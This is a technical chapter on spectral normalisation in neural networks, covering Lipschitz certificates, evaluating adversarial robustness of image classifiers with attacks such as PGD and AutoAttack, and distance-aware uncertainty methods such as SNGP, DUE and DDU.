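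All these certificates are valid only if the stated Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound. LipNeXt's optimiser approximates its rotations and restores exact orthogonality only at the end of each epoch, and training uses 16-bit arithmetic. If each of 32 blocks had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's bound would be 1.03 and every certified radius would be about 3% smaller. Dividing each radius by the product of the finished matrices' measured norms accounts for errors in the weights, but not for rounding in the forward pass.

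## Testing resistance to attacks

Many spectrally normalised networks have Lipschitz bounds too loose to certify a useful radius. The example network, with a bound of about 128, needs a margin of 10 to certify a radius of 0.055. Such a network may still be much harder to fool than an ordinary one, but researchers can only find out by attacking it. They measure the empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed. In the published tests, normalisation helps most when researchers combine it with adversarial training. On its own, its effect has been small and inconsistent.

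### How to attack a normalised network

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent, which starts at or near the original image and repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad g = \nabla_x\,\text{loss}(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the radius. $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Many papers instead limit the change to each colour value separately, which makes $\epsilon$ an ℓ∞ radius. The attack then steps along the sign of $g$ and clips every entry of $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With a single step of size $\epsilon$, this is the fast gradient sign method. A single step works well only if the loss is nearly linear over that distance.

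AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has become the usual minimum standard for testing robustness. It combines two iterative gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. A defence with unusual parts also needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Spectral normalisation does not need one, because a trained network divides its weights by fixed numbers and the gradient passes through as usual.

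The test also needs a control network with the same architecture, data and tuning effort but no normalisation. The test should compare both networks at several perturbation radii, starting at zero. The Parseval network's lead over a standard network, for example, varied with the size of the perturbation.

### Signs of uninformative gradients

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient does not lead it to adversarial examples that exist. For instance, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 does not remove any adversarial examples, but it can make an attack fail. A margin of 1.5 becomes 150, so the probability of each wrong class falls to $e^{-150}$ or less, about $10^{-65}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

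Unnormalised networks tend to have larger scores, so this fault can inflate the control's accuracy and hide a benefit of normalisation. One of AutoAttack's losses avoids it by dividing the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale of the scores cancels out.

Several observations suggest that an attack has failed for reasons of this kind:

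| Observation | What one would expect from a working attack |
|---|---|
| One large step fools more images than many small ones | Small steps can follow a curved loss that one step misjudges |
| Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails | The gradient should find such perturbations faster |
| Adversarial examples made for the control work better than a direct attack | A direct attack uses the network's own gradients |
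| Accuracy keeps falling as steps or random starts increase | The result should settle once the search is thorough |
| Accuracy stays high at very large radii | A large enough perturbation can replace the image |

The last check can prove that an attack is too weak. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier's accuracy on these identical images can exceed the share of the most common class, so if accuracy under attack is clearly higher, the attack missed perturbations that would have lowered it.

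### Adding normalisation to adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the training images with perturbed versions that raise the current network's loss. The resulting networks often do far better on perturbed training images than on perturbed test images. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) capped every layer's spectral norm to reduce this gap. They estimated the norms of convolutions by power iteration through the layer and used no batch normalisation, weight decay or dropout. For each network they tried four to six caps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation images.

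They used three training schemes. The first perturbs each image with one gradient step, and the second takes 15 steps, each 2/15 of the radius long. The third, Wasserstein risk minimisation, sets no radius and instead subtracts a penalty for long perturbations:

$$\max_\delta\ \text{loss}(f(x+\delta),\,y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first without and then with normalisation, under the same kind of attack as in training. The first two schemes limit the Euclidean length of the perturbations. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

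| Dataset and network | One step | 15 steps | Penalised length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 54 → 63 | 50 → 62 | 61 → 65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Not tested | 49 → 55 | 63 → 66 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Not tested | 53 → 58 | 66 → 67 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 36 → 49 | 35 → 48 | 35 → 52 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 76 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 83 → 84 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 91 → 96 | 96 → 97 | 88 → 90 |

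Farnia and colleagues give the gains for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 as 9, 11 and 4 percentage points; the second appears to be 12 in the table because of rounding. They also ran ℓ∞ versions on CIFAR-10, where normalisation raised accuracy under the 15-step attack from 44% to 54% for AlexNet and from 44% to 53% for ResNet. Across all 42 combinations of dataset, network and training scheme, including ordinary training, accuracy rose in 31 and stayed the same to the nearest point in 11. It never fell, but the options included no cap at all, which gave the best result in three cases.

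Most of the benefit seems to come from less overfitting. Under the 15-step attack, the AlexNet without spectral normalisation scored 99% on its training images and 50% on test images, compared with 92% and 62% with it. Other ways of reducing overfitting also helped. On the validation images, accuracy was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. This comparison favours spectral normalisation, because Farnia and colleagues tuned its cap but reported only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. Each figure also has a sampling error of about two points, because it is based on 500 images.

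Estimating the norm from the flattened kernel lost much of the advantage. With the same nominal cap of 1.6, the two convolutional layers had true norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy was 55% instead of 60%. Again, the cap was the one that had worked best for the other method.

The attacks were weak by present standards. Farnia and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which did not yet exist, and they tested each network mainly against the kind of attack used to train it. A network trained on single-step perturbations can learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to iterative ones, so the gain of 9 points is less convincing than the gain of 11. In the third scheme, the size of the perturbation depends on the network. If the loss has slope $s$ in its steepest direction, the best penalised perturbation is about $s/\lambda$ long. A network with half the slope is therefore attacked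 with perturbations half as long, and some of the 4-point gain may come from this.

Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation for the gains. Farnia and colleagues measured the loss gradient at the training images of normalised AlexNets and found that its length was well distributed, with no sign of collapse to zero.

Farnia and colleagues used an attack radius of 2.44 on CIFAR-10, which was 5% of the average length of an image vector. That implies an average length of about 49, which ordinary photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1 would not reach. They therefore probably rescaled the images, so 2.44 is not directly comparable with the radius of 36/255 common in certification.

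AlexNet with spectral normalisation but without adversarial training resisted all three attacks better than an ordinary AlexNet. Adversarial training alone helped more, and combining the two helped most.

### Two broken links between norms and fragility

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang dispute the usual reason for controlling layer norms. According to that reasoning, large layer norms lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, which implies a large local constant near the data, which in turn means that small perturbations change the predictions. Liang and Huang argue that the first two steps do not follow.

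The first step fails because layers can cancel each other. Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have a Lipschitz constant of 0 even when every layer has an arbitrarily large norm, as in the earlier example whose output is always 0.

The second step fails because a network can be steep only where there are no data. Suppose one class sits at $x=-1$ and the other at $x=1$, and the sign of the score decides between them:

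$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(1000x+1) - \text{ReLU}(1000x-1) - 1$$

This score is −1 for inputs below −0.001, 1 for inputs above 0.001, and rises with a slope of 1,000 in between. It is flat around both data points, and no perturbation shorter than 1 changes either prediction. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a network can classify every input correctly under all perturbations up to $\epsilon$ and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

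Both results are correct, but a small global constant is still useful. In the example, dividing the score of 1 by the constant of 1,000 certifies a radius of only 0.001. The function $f(x)=x$ makes the same predictions with a constant of 1, so it certifies the full radius of 1. Someone who only has to withstand today's attacks might accept either network, but anyone who needs to certify a larger radius than 0.001 has to use $f(x)=x$ or find a good local bound for the first network.

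### Norm control under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang tested whether norm control helps in practice by training four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary images and several methods of limiting layer norms. The method closest to spectral normalisation clips the singular values of each convolution. Because all the networks had almost no robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255, Liang and Huang compared them at 1/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

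| Network | No limit | Clipped at 2.0 | Clipped at 1.5 | Clipped at 1.0 | Clipped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

The tightest limit reduced robustness in all four networks, by between 1.8 and 11.4 points. Looser limits raised ResNet's robustness by up to 6.2 points but lowered that of VGG and RegNet. Clean accuracy rose at every limit for all the networks except VGG. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy was clearer with strong weight decay, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in all four networks. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights has to become less flat near the data to stay accurate, because the training loss rewards only accuracy.

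The results show that limiting convolution weights is no substitute for adversarial training. They are weaker evidence against a properly bounded network, because ResNets, SENets and RegNets normally contain batch normalisation, which can undo the limits. Liang and Huang also give only one figure per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of a two- or three-point difference comes from chance in training.

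They then trained the same architectures with three methods of adversarial training and measured each layer's ℓ∞ norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The robust networks had norms similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, most clearly for ResNet and SENet. The ranking could differ for spectral norms, which can be larger or smaller than ℓ∞ norms by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's dimensions, or 256 for a layer with 65,536 inputs and as many outputs. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness requires small layer norms.

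### Converting between ℓ∞ and Euclidean radii

Liang and Huang also attacked a published network built from orthogonal BCOP layers. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 8.4%, worse than random guessing, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time reached about 59.5%.

The two kinds of network had prepared for very different perturbations. A perturbation that changes each of $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$ can have a Euclidean length of up to

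$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can therefore move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74. This is about twelve times the radius of 36/255 at which researchers usually certify Lipschitz-constrained networks. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a certificate covering all of these changes would need a margin of 2.46, compared with 0.2 at the usual radius.

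The 8.4% is therefore consistent with all of the network's certificates. But it shows that a guarantee at a small Euclidean radius gives little assurance over a much larger ℓ∞ box, which is a real limitation for anyone facing ℓ∞ attacks. The mismatch grows with image size, and for a 224 × 224-pixel colour image the same box extends to a Euclidean distance of about 12.2.

The comparison at 1/255 was closer to the range in which certificates operate, because that box reaches 0.22.

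### Reducing the slope near the data

The attack used in adversarial training helps explain how the trained networks can be robust without small layer norms. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compares this attack with power iteration. Near an input $x$, a perturbation of a given length changes the scores most when it points along the leading singular vector of the Jacobian $J(x)$. Each attack step makes a forward and a backward pass through the network, which amounts to multiplying by $J(x)$ and then by its transpose. A single-step attack is like stopping power iteration after one round, when the vector may still be far from the leading direction.

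Training on such perturbations therefore penalises the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image. For Euclidean perturbations, the corresponding training loss is

$$\text{loss}(f(x),\,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma(J(x))^2$$

Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to data-dependent operator norm regularisation under strict conditions. The perturbations must be so small that no ReLU switches on or off, and the step size before projection must tend to infinity. The attack must also maximise the distance between the scores for the original and perturbed images, so the theorem does not cover attacks on the usual cross-entropy loss. In practice, networks trained with either method stayed close to linear over the whole radius used in training, so the two methods were closer to equivalent than the conditions suggest.

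In their main experiment, Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four ways: with ordinary training, adversarial training, the local penalty above, and Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the norms of the weight matrices. They set the strength of both penalties so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. To see the effect on slopes, they computed all the singular values of the Jacobian at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. Adversarial training and the local penalty greatly reduced the singular values, while the penalty on weight matrices left them almost unchanged. Under a ten-step attack, adversarial training and the local penalty gave equal robustness, and the penalty on weight matrices gave little more robustness than ordinary training. They report that longer attacks led to the same conclusions.

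Batch normalisation also complicates this comparison, because all the convolutional networks contained it and it may have cancelled the effect of the penalty on weight matrices. A cap without batch normalisation, as in the AlexNet experiments of Farnia and colleagues, might have reduced the slopes.

The local penalty takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because it needs several passes through the network for every image. The penalty on weight matrices needs only one round of power iteration per training step. But a small slope at the training images does not guarantee a small slope elsewhere. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training and the local penalty made the network more stable around test images but had no effect around random points far from the data.

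### Large gains in weak tests

Some papers report much larger benefits. In *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Pan and Mishra (2021) claim that their method improves robustness by 61% on average over the best existing spectral normalisation. Both methods are in fact penalties like Yoshida and Miyato's. Pan and Mishra's estimates the norms faster by splitting kernels into one-dimensional parts and applying a Fourier transform. The table gives percentage accuracy for German traffic signs and for road images from which a network predicts the steering direction. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction.

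| Images and training | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, no penalty | 83.5 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 40.1 |
| Traffic signs, earlier penalty | 91.7 | 88.3 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Traffic signs, new penalty | 95.5 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Steering, no penalty | 99.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Steering, earlier penalty | 98.6 | 69.9 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Steering, new penalty | 99.4 | 71.4 | 40.1 | 34.9 |

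Averaged over the three attacks and a fourth, which changes a few selected pixels, the new penalty leads the earlier one by about 10 points on traffic signs and 4 points on steering. The 61% seems to come from a comparison with the unprotected steering network, which was 8.3% accurate under the fast gradient sign method.

The attacks were also too weak. A search for the shortest perturbation has no fixed radius, so it should eventually fool an ordinary network on almost every image, and the useful result is the length of the perturbations it needed. The unprotected traffic-sign network still classified 40% to 46% of images correctly under attack, so the attacks evidently stopped too early, at least on that network.

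Pan and Mishra increased the radius of the fast gradient sign method from 0 to 1 and found that the new penalty kept accuracy on traffic signs above 50% until the radius reached 0.64. If pixel values lay between 0 and 1, as this range suggests, an attacker could have turned every sign the same grey at a radius of 0.5. A network cannot tell 43 kinds of sign apart in identical grey images, so the single-step attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the network.

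Pan and Mishra may have tested their networks on images already used in training. They reshuffled the images into new training and test sets every ten epochs for the traffic signs and every 50 for the steering images. Unless they restarted training each time, the networks had already trained on most of the images in the later test sets. Pan and Mishra also report no iterative attack with a fixed radius and no AutoAttack, so their results do not establish how robust the networks are.

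More recent work uses stronger attacks but often combines normalisation with other defences. Dhar and colleagues (2026) combine capped convolutions with random filters and random noise inside the network. On chest X-rays, their network had a clean accuracy of 89.5% and kept 86.9% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, while an adversarially trained network fell from 89.1% to 74.2%. On images of skin lesions, accuracy under attack was 65.8% for their network and 54.2% for the adversarially trained one. The main attack comparisons do not include a network that has capped convolutions but no randomness, so they do not show how much normalisation contributed.

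The randomness also makes the attack results harder to trust. Under a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255, accuracy on the X-rays fell by only 0.9 points, and Dhar and colleagues say the changing noise makes longer attacks less effective. But disrupting the attacker's search does not remove the adversarial examples, and they acknowledge that attacks that average over the noise have often broken earlier random defences.

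Their certificate does not establish that the network resists attacks. They state that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and that a stack of blocks has the same limit, but multiplying the limits for ten such blocks gives a bound of 1,024. A more informative test would average the gradient over many random draws of the noise at every attack step, and would run the same attack on a copy of the network trained and tested without noise.

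## Building distance-aware uncertainty

An attacker's perturbation keeps an input close to the training data, but an uncertainty estimate also has to handle inputs unlike anything in that data. Limiting how much a network stretches the distances between inputs is not enough to identify these unfamiliar inputs. Distance-aware methods therefore use normalised residual layers to keep different inputs apart, and a new output layer to lower confidence as inputs move away from the training examples.

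### Why an ordinary classifier is confident far from its data

An ordinary classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features $h(x)$. Suppose a classifier has one feature $h$ and two classes, with training examples at $h=-2$ for class A and $h=2$ for class B. The score in favour of B is $s = 2h$, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At the training example $h=2$, the score is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. At $h=20$, the score is 40 and the confidence is within $4\times10^{-18}$ of 1, although the nearest training example is 18 away.

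Confidence here depends on the distance from the decision boundary at $h=0$. This is a sensible measure of ambiguity, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for test inputs from the same source as the training data. It is much less useful if the source may have changed. If there were a second feature that the classifier ignored, an input could move a thousand units along that feature and still get a confidence of 0.98.

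Training tends to make this worse. Larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified examples, so the optimiser stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes. The network becomes insensitive to changes in other directions, which may be the ones that distinguish an unfamiliar input. Averaging several networks does not solve this if they are all confident in the same region without training data.

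### The worst-case argument

Liu and colleagues derive their worst-case strategy from a game in which the model predicts a probability for each class and nature then chooses the true label. Outside the training domain, nature may choose the label that gives the model the largest loss.

The Brier score measures the damage. It is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model predicts $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the true class is $j$, the loss is

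$$\sum_{k=1}^K p_k^2 - 2p_j + 1$$

In the worst case, the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability, which is at most $1/K$. The squared probabilities sum to at least $1/K$, so the worst-case loss is at least $1-1/K$. Only the uniform prediction, $1/K$ for every class, reaches this minimum. With ten classes, its loss is always 0.9. Giving one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each can lead to a loss of 1.81. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of scoring rules that includes the log score.

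The uniform prediction is the best choice for inputs outside the training domain. If it is unclear whether an input belongs to the domain, Liu and colleagues average the trained model's prediction with the uniform one. They weight the model's prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the domain, and the uniform prediction by the probability that it doesn't.

The conclusion assumes that nature is an adversary and that the classes are clearly distinct. CIFAR-10 contains no pickup trucks, but "truck", one of its ten classes, is a reasonable label for them. If "truck" counts as correct, predicting it with a probability of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.009, while the uniform prediction still gives a loss of 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this case but exclude it from their analysis. Uniform predictions suit applications where a confident mistake is much worse than an unnecessary warning.

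The argument also shows only that a model needs to detect whether an input belongs to the training domain. Distance is one way to judge this, and the estimated density of training data around the input is another. The formal definition of distance awareness in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is also flawed, because it requires uncertainty to rise with the average squared distance to the training data. In the example with data at −2 and 2, this average is 4 at the empty midpoint and 8 at the training examples, so a model that followed the definition literally would be more certain in the gap than at the training data. A useful estimate has to give more weight to the nearest examples, as the output layer chosen by Liu and colleagues does.

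### Two conditions

The first condition for distance awareness concerns the output layer, whose uncertainty has to reflect distances between features. A Gaussian process meets it. This model treats the unknown score function as random and assumes that inputs with similar features have similar scores. The usual measure of similarity is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(h,h') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|h-h'\|_2^2\right)$$

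Before training, the variance of every score is 1. Each training example reduces the variance nearby, and the effect fades quickly with distance. The table is based on an exact Gaussian process fitted to the two training examples, assuming their scores contain no noise.

| Feature $h$ | Ordinary confidence | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the classes | 0.50 | 0.96 |
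| 2, a training example | 0.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | Almost exactly 1 | 1 |

The second condition is that the feature map $h(x)$ must be bi-Lipschitz. If the network maps an input unlike the training data to $h=2$, the variance there is 0 and the Gaussian process cannot detect the mistake.

Liu and colleagues illustrated both conditions with two moon-shaped clusters of 500 points each and a third cluster that they left out of the training data. An exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates was uncertain everywhere except near the data. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the decision boundary. A network with a Gaussian process output layer but no normalisation did little better, because its features did not preserve the relevant distances. A network of 12 residual layers with both the Gaussian process output layer and normalisation came close to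 the exact Gaussian process. In a similar test, a normalised network with an ordinary output layer was still highly confident away from the data.

The test is easier than image classification in one respect. Its network expands two coordinates into 128 features, so it does not have to discard information, whereas an image classifier usually compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features.

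### What residual blocks guarantee

A residual block computes $x + g(x)$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two inputs and $\Delta g$ the difference between the branch's outputs for them. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha$, then $\|\Delta g\|_2 \le \alpha\|\Delta\|_2$. The block's outputs differ by $\Delta + \Delta g$, and the triangle inequality gives the upper limit:

$$\|\Delta + \Delta g\|_2 \le \|\Delta\|_2 + \|\Delta g\|_2 \le (1+\alpha)\|\Delta\|_2$$

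For the lower limit, write $\Delta$ as $(\Delta + \Delta g) - \Delta g$. The same inequality gives $\|\Delta\|_2 \le \|\Delta + \Delta g\|_2 + \|\Delta g\|_2$, and therefore

$$\|\Delta + \Delta g\|_2 \ge \|\Delta\|_2 - \|\Delta g\|_2 \ge (1-\alpha)\|\Delta\|_2$$

If $\alpha < 1$, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. For $L$ blocks in a row, the limits multiply to $(1-\alpha)^L$ and $(1+\alpha)^L$.

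| Blocks | α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

The bounds in the last row guarantee almost nothing, because two inputs a distance of 1 apart may end up $10^{-10}$ apart, too close for any practical output layer to distinguish. These bounds cannot be tightened, since branches that compute $-\alpha x$ shrink every distance by the smallest factor and branches that compute $\alpha x$ stretch it by the largest. A trained network may stay far from both extremes, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

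Liu and colleagues state the result for $\alpha \le 1$, but at $\alpha = 1$ the lower limit is 0. For example, with the branch $g(x) = -x$, the block $x + g(x)$ sends every input to the same point. A small $\alpha$ gives a useful guarantee but keeps each block close to the identity, which limits what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances approximately and tune the norm bound on validation data. The proof also requires as many features as input values, since a linear layer that reduces the dimension always maps some different inputs to the same point.

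The guarantee covers only Euclidean distance, but adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning while changing few of the input numbers. Liu and colleagues correctly note that limits on one distance imply limits on the other. If two inputs are $\rho$ times as far apart in meaning as in Euclidean distance, the limits $L_1$ and $L_2$ become $L_1/\rho$ and $L_2/\rho$, so with $\rho = 10$ a lower limit of 0.125 becomes 0.0125. However, this conversion does not make the network more sensitive to "not" than to a harmless change of wording. Spectral normalisation limits all directions equally, so training has to teach the network which differences matter.

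### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the two conditions. An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with one row and one column per training example, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of their number. SNGP uses an approximation that fits into ordinary training:

1. At every training step, estimate the spectral norm of each hidden layer and cap it at $c$.
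2. Pass the features $h(x)$ through a fixed random layer to obtain $D$ random features $\phi(x)$.
3. Compute the score as $\phi(x)^\top\beta$, and train $\beta$ and the hidden layers by gradient descent as usual.
4. During the last pass through the training data, add up a matrix that records which directions in the random features the data cover.
5. Invert this matrix once to obtain the covariance $\Sigma$ of the output weights.
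6. For a new input, compute the score and its variance, then reduce the score according to the variance.

The random features in step 2 replace the kernel. They are

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(A\,h(x) + r)$$

where the entries of $A$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $r$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Neither changes during training. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of terms of the form $2\cos a\cos b = \cos(a-b) + \cos(a+b)$. The random offsets make $\cos(a+b)$ average to zero. The other term averages to $\exp(-\frac12\|h-h'\|_2^2)$, because $a-b$ is a normally distributed multiple of the distance between $h$ and $h'$. The inner product therefore approximates the RBF kernel. With $D = 1{,}024$, the value in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the approximate similarity of two very distant inputs is not exactly 0 but varies around it by about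 0.03.

The output layer is now a linear model with $D$ weights per class. Training finds the most probable weights, and a Laplace approximation describes the uncertainty around them by a normal distribution whose spread depends on the curvature of the loss. For two classes and a prior variance of 1, its covariance satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. Each example makes the model more certain along its own feature vector. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay fixed while the program adds up this matrix, but Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train them made no significant difference.

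The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes the variance depend on the predicted probabilities of the training examples as well as on distance. The weight is 0.25 for an example with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.018 at 0.982, so halving the variance at one location would take 4 examples of the first kind or about 57 of the second. A sparse region of easily classified examples can therefore keep almost the same variance as an empty region.

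For a new input, the variance of the score is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

With 1,024 features, this takes about a million multiplications, compared with about 38 million for a single 3×3 convolution with 64 input and output channels on a 32×32 image.

The final step uses the mean-field correction, which approximates the average probability over all plausible scores without sampling them:

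$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\phi(x)^\top\beta}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}$$

A score of 4 with a variance of 0 stays at 4 and gives a confidence of 0.98. With a variance of 10, the score is divided by $\sqrt{4.93} = 2.22$, which lowers it to 1.80 and the confidence to 0.86. In the two-class case, the correction never changes the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps the sign of the score. Sampling scores from the normal distribution also takes little compute, because it needs only one pass through the network, and Liu and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

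The correction alone cannot make predictions uniform. In the basic version, the variance is at most about 1, which lowers a score of 4 only to 3.39 and the confidence to 0.97. Larger variances require a larger kernel amplitude, which multiplies the kernel. Liu and colleagues set the amplitude on held-out data from the training source, where it works much like the temperature in standard calibration methods. Far from the training data, most of the fall in confidence must come from the score, which returns to 0 in a Gaussian process because the input resembles none of the training examples.

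### Random features with large datasets

van Amersfoort and colleagues object that this behaviour disappears as the dataset grows. A linear model with 1,024 weights has only 1,024 directions in which it can be uncertain. Distant inputs still have slightly overlapping random features, so enough data will eventually determine the score everywhere, including in places without any examples. An exact Gaussian process does not have this fault, because it is not limited to a fixed number of features.

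They demonstrated the effect on a regression problem whose data left a gap between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty interval in the gap was wide after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million points from the same distribution, it was as narrow as the interval at the data. Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), gave similar intervals in the gap for both dataset sizes.

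On a regression example from the same paper, Liu and colleagues found that SNGP's output layer closely followed an exact Gaussian process, apart from some ripples caused by the cosines. The mean of a variational Gaussian process, the kind DUE uses, did not return to zero away from the data, though they add that a newer variational method might correct this. Their result concerns the mean, so it is compatible with the earlier one about the variance with very large datasets.

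For continuous streams of data, Liu and colleagues replace the sum in $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a moving average. This would also stop the variance from shrinking just because the dataset is larger, but the result would no longer be the Laplace approximation's variance. Anyone who trains SNGP on millions of examples should check the variance on inputs clearly unlike the training data.

### DUE and inducing points

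DUE keeps the normalised residual network but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of artificial examples that represent the training data. With $n$ training examples and $m$ inducing points, the computation grows with $m^2n$ instead of $n^3$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten inducing points, $m^2n$ is $5\times10^6$ and $n^3$ is $1.25\times10^{14}$.

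Before training, DUE runs a random subset of the training images through the network and clusters their features. The cluster centres become the initial inducing points, and the average distance between the features sets the scale of the kernel. The optimiser then adjusts the network, the kernel and the inducing points together. With ten inducing points on CIFAR-10, DUE ran 3% slower than an ordinary softmax classifier.

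Normalisation is especially important here because the training objective of such a model encourages feature collapse. Once the model fits the data, the part of the loss that can still fall is roughly the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix. Ignoring noise, the determinant for two examples with similarity $k$ is $1-k^2$. Raising the similarity from 0 to 0.99 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.02 and its logarithm from 0 to −3.9. The optimiser can therefore reduce the loss by moving training examples closer together in feature space. Inputs unlike the training data are not part of the loss, but they also collapse onto the training features if they differ from the training data only along directions that the network has removed.

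An earlier model of this kind, GPDNN, reduced the features to 25 dimensions before the Gaussian process. DUE keeps all 640 features of its residual network, which lowers the risk of collapse. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, whereas DUE also divides the learned scales of each batch normalisation layer to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant within a chosen bound. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalisation factors of up to about 12, and 95% of the factors for individual channels were greater than 1. Factors of this size can push a branch's Lipschitz constant far above the limit of 1 in the proof.

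### DDU and class densities

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the Gaussian process is necessary at all. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits one normal distribution to the features of each class and adds these up, weighted by the frequency $\pi_k$ of each class:

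$$q(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(h;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the features in class $k$. A low density $q(h)$ indicates an unfamiliar input. Fitting the distributions takes one pass through the training data and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

DDU's main advantage is that it separates epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and falls when the training set includes more similar examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more data does not remove it. SNGP's corrected confidence combines the two. A confidence of 0.86 can come from a score of 4 with a variance of 10, or from a score of 1.80 with no variance. SNGP users can recover some of this information by reporting the variance separately.

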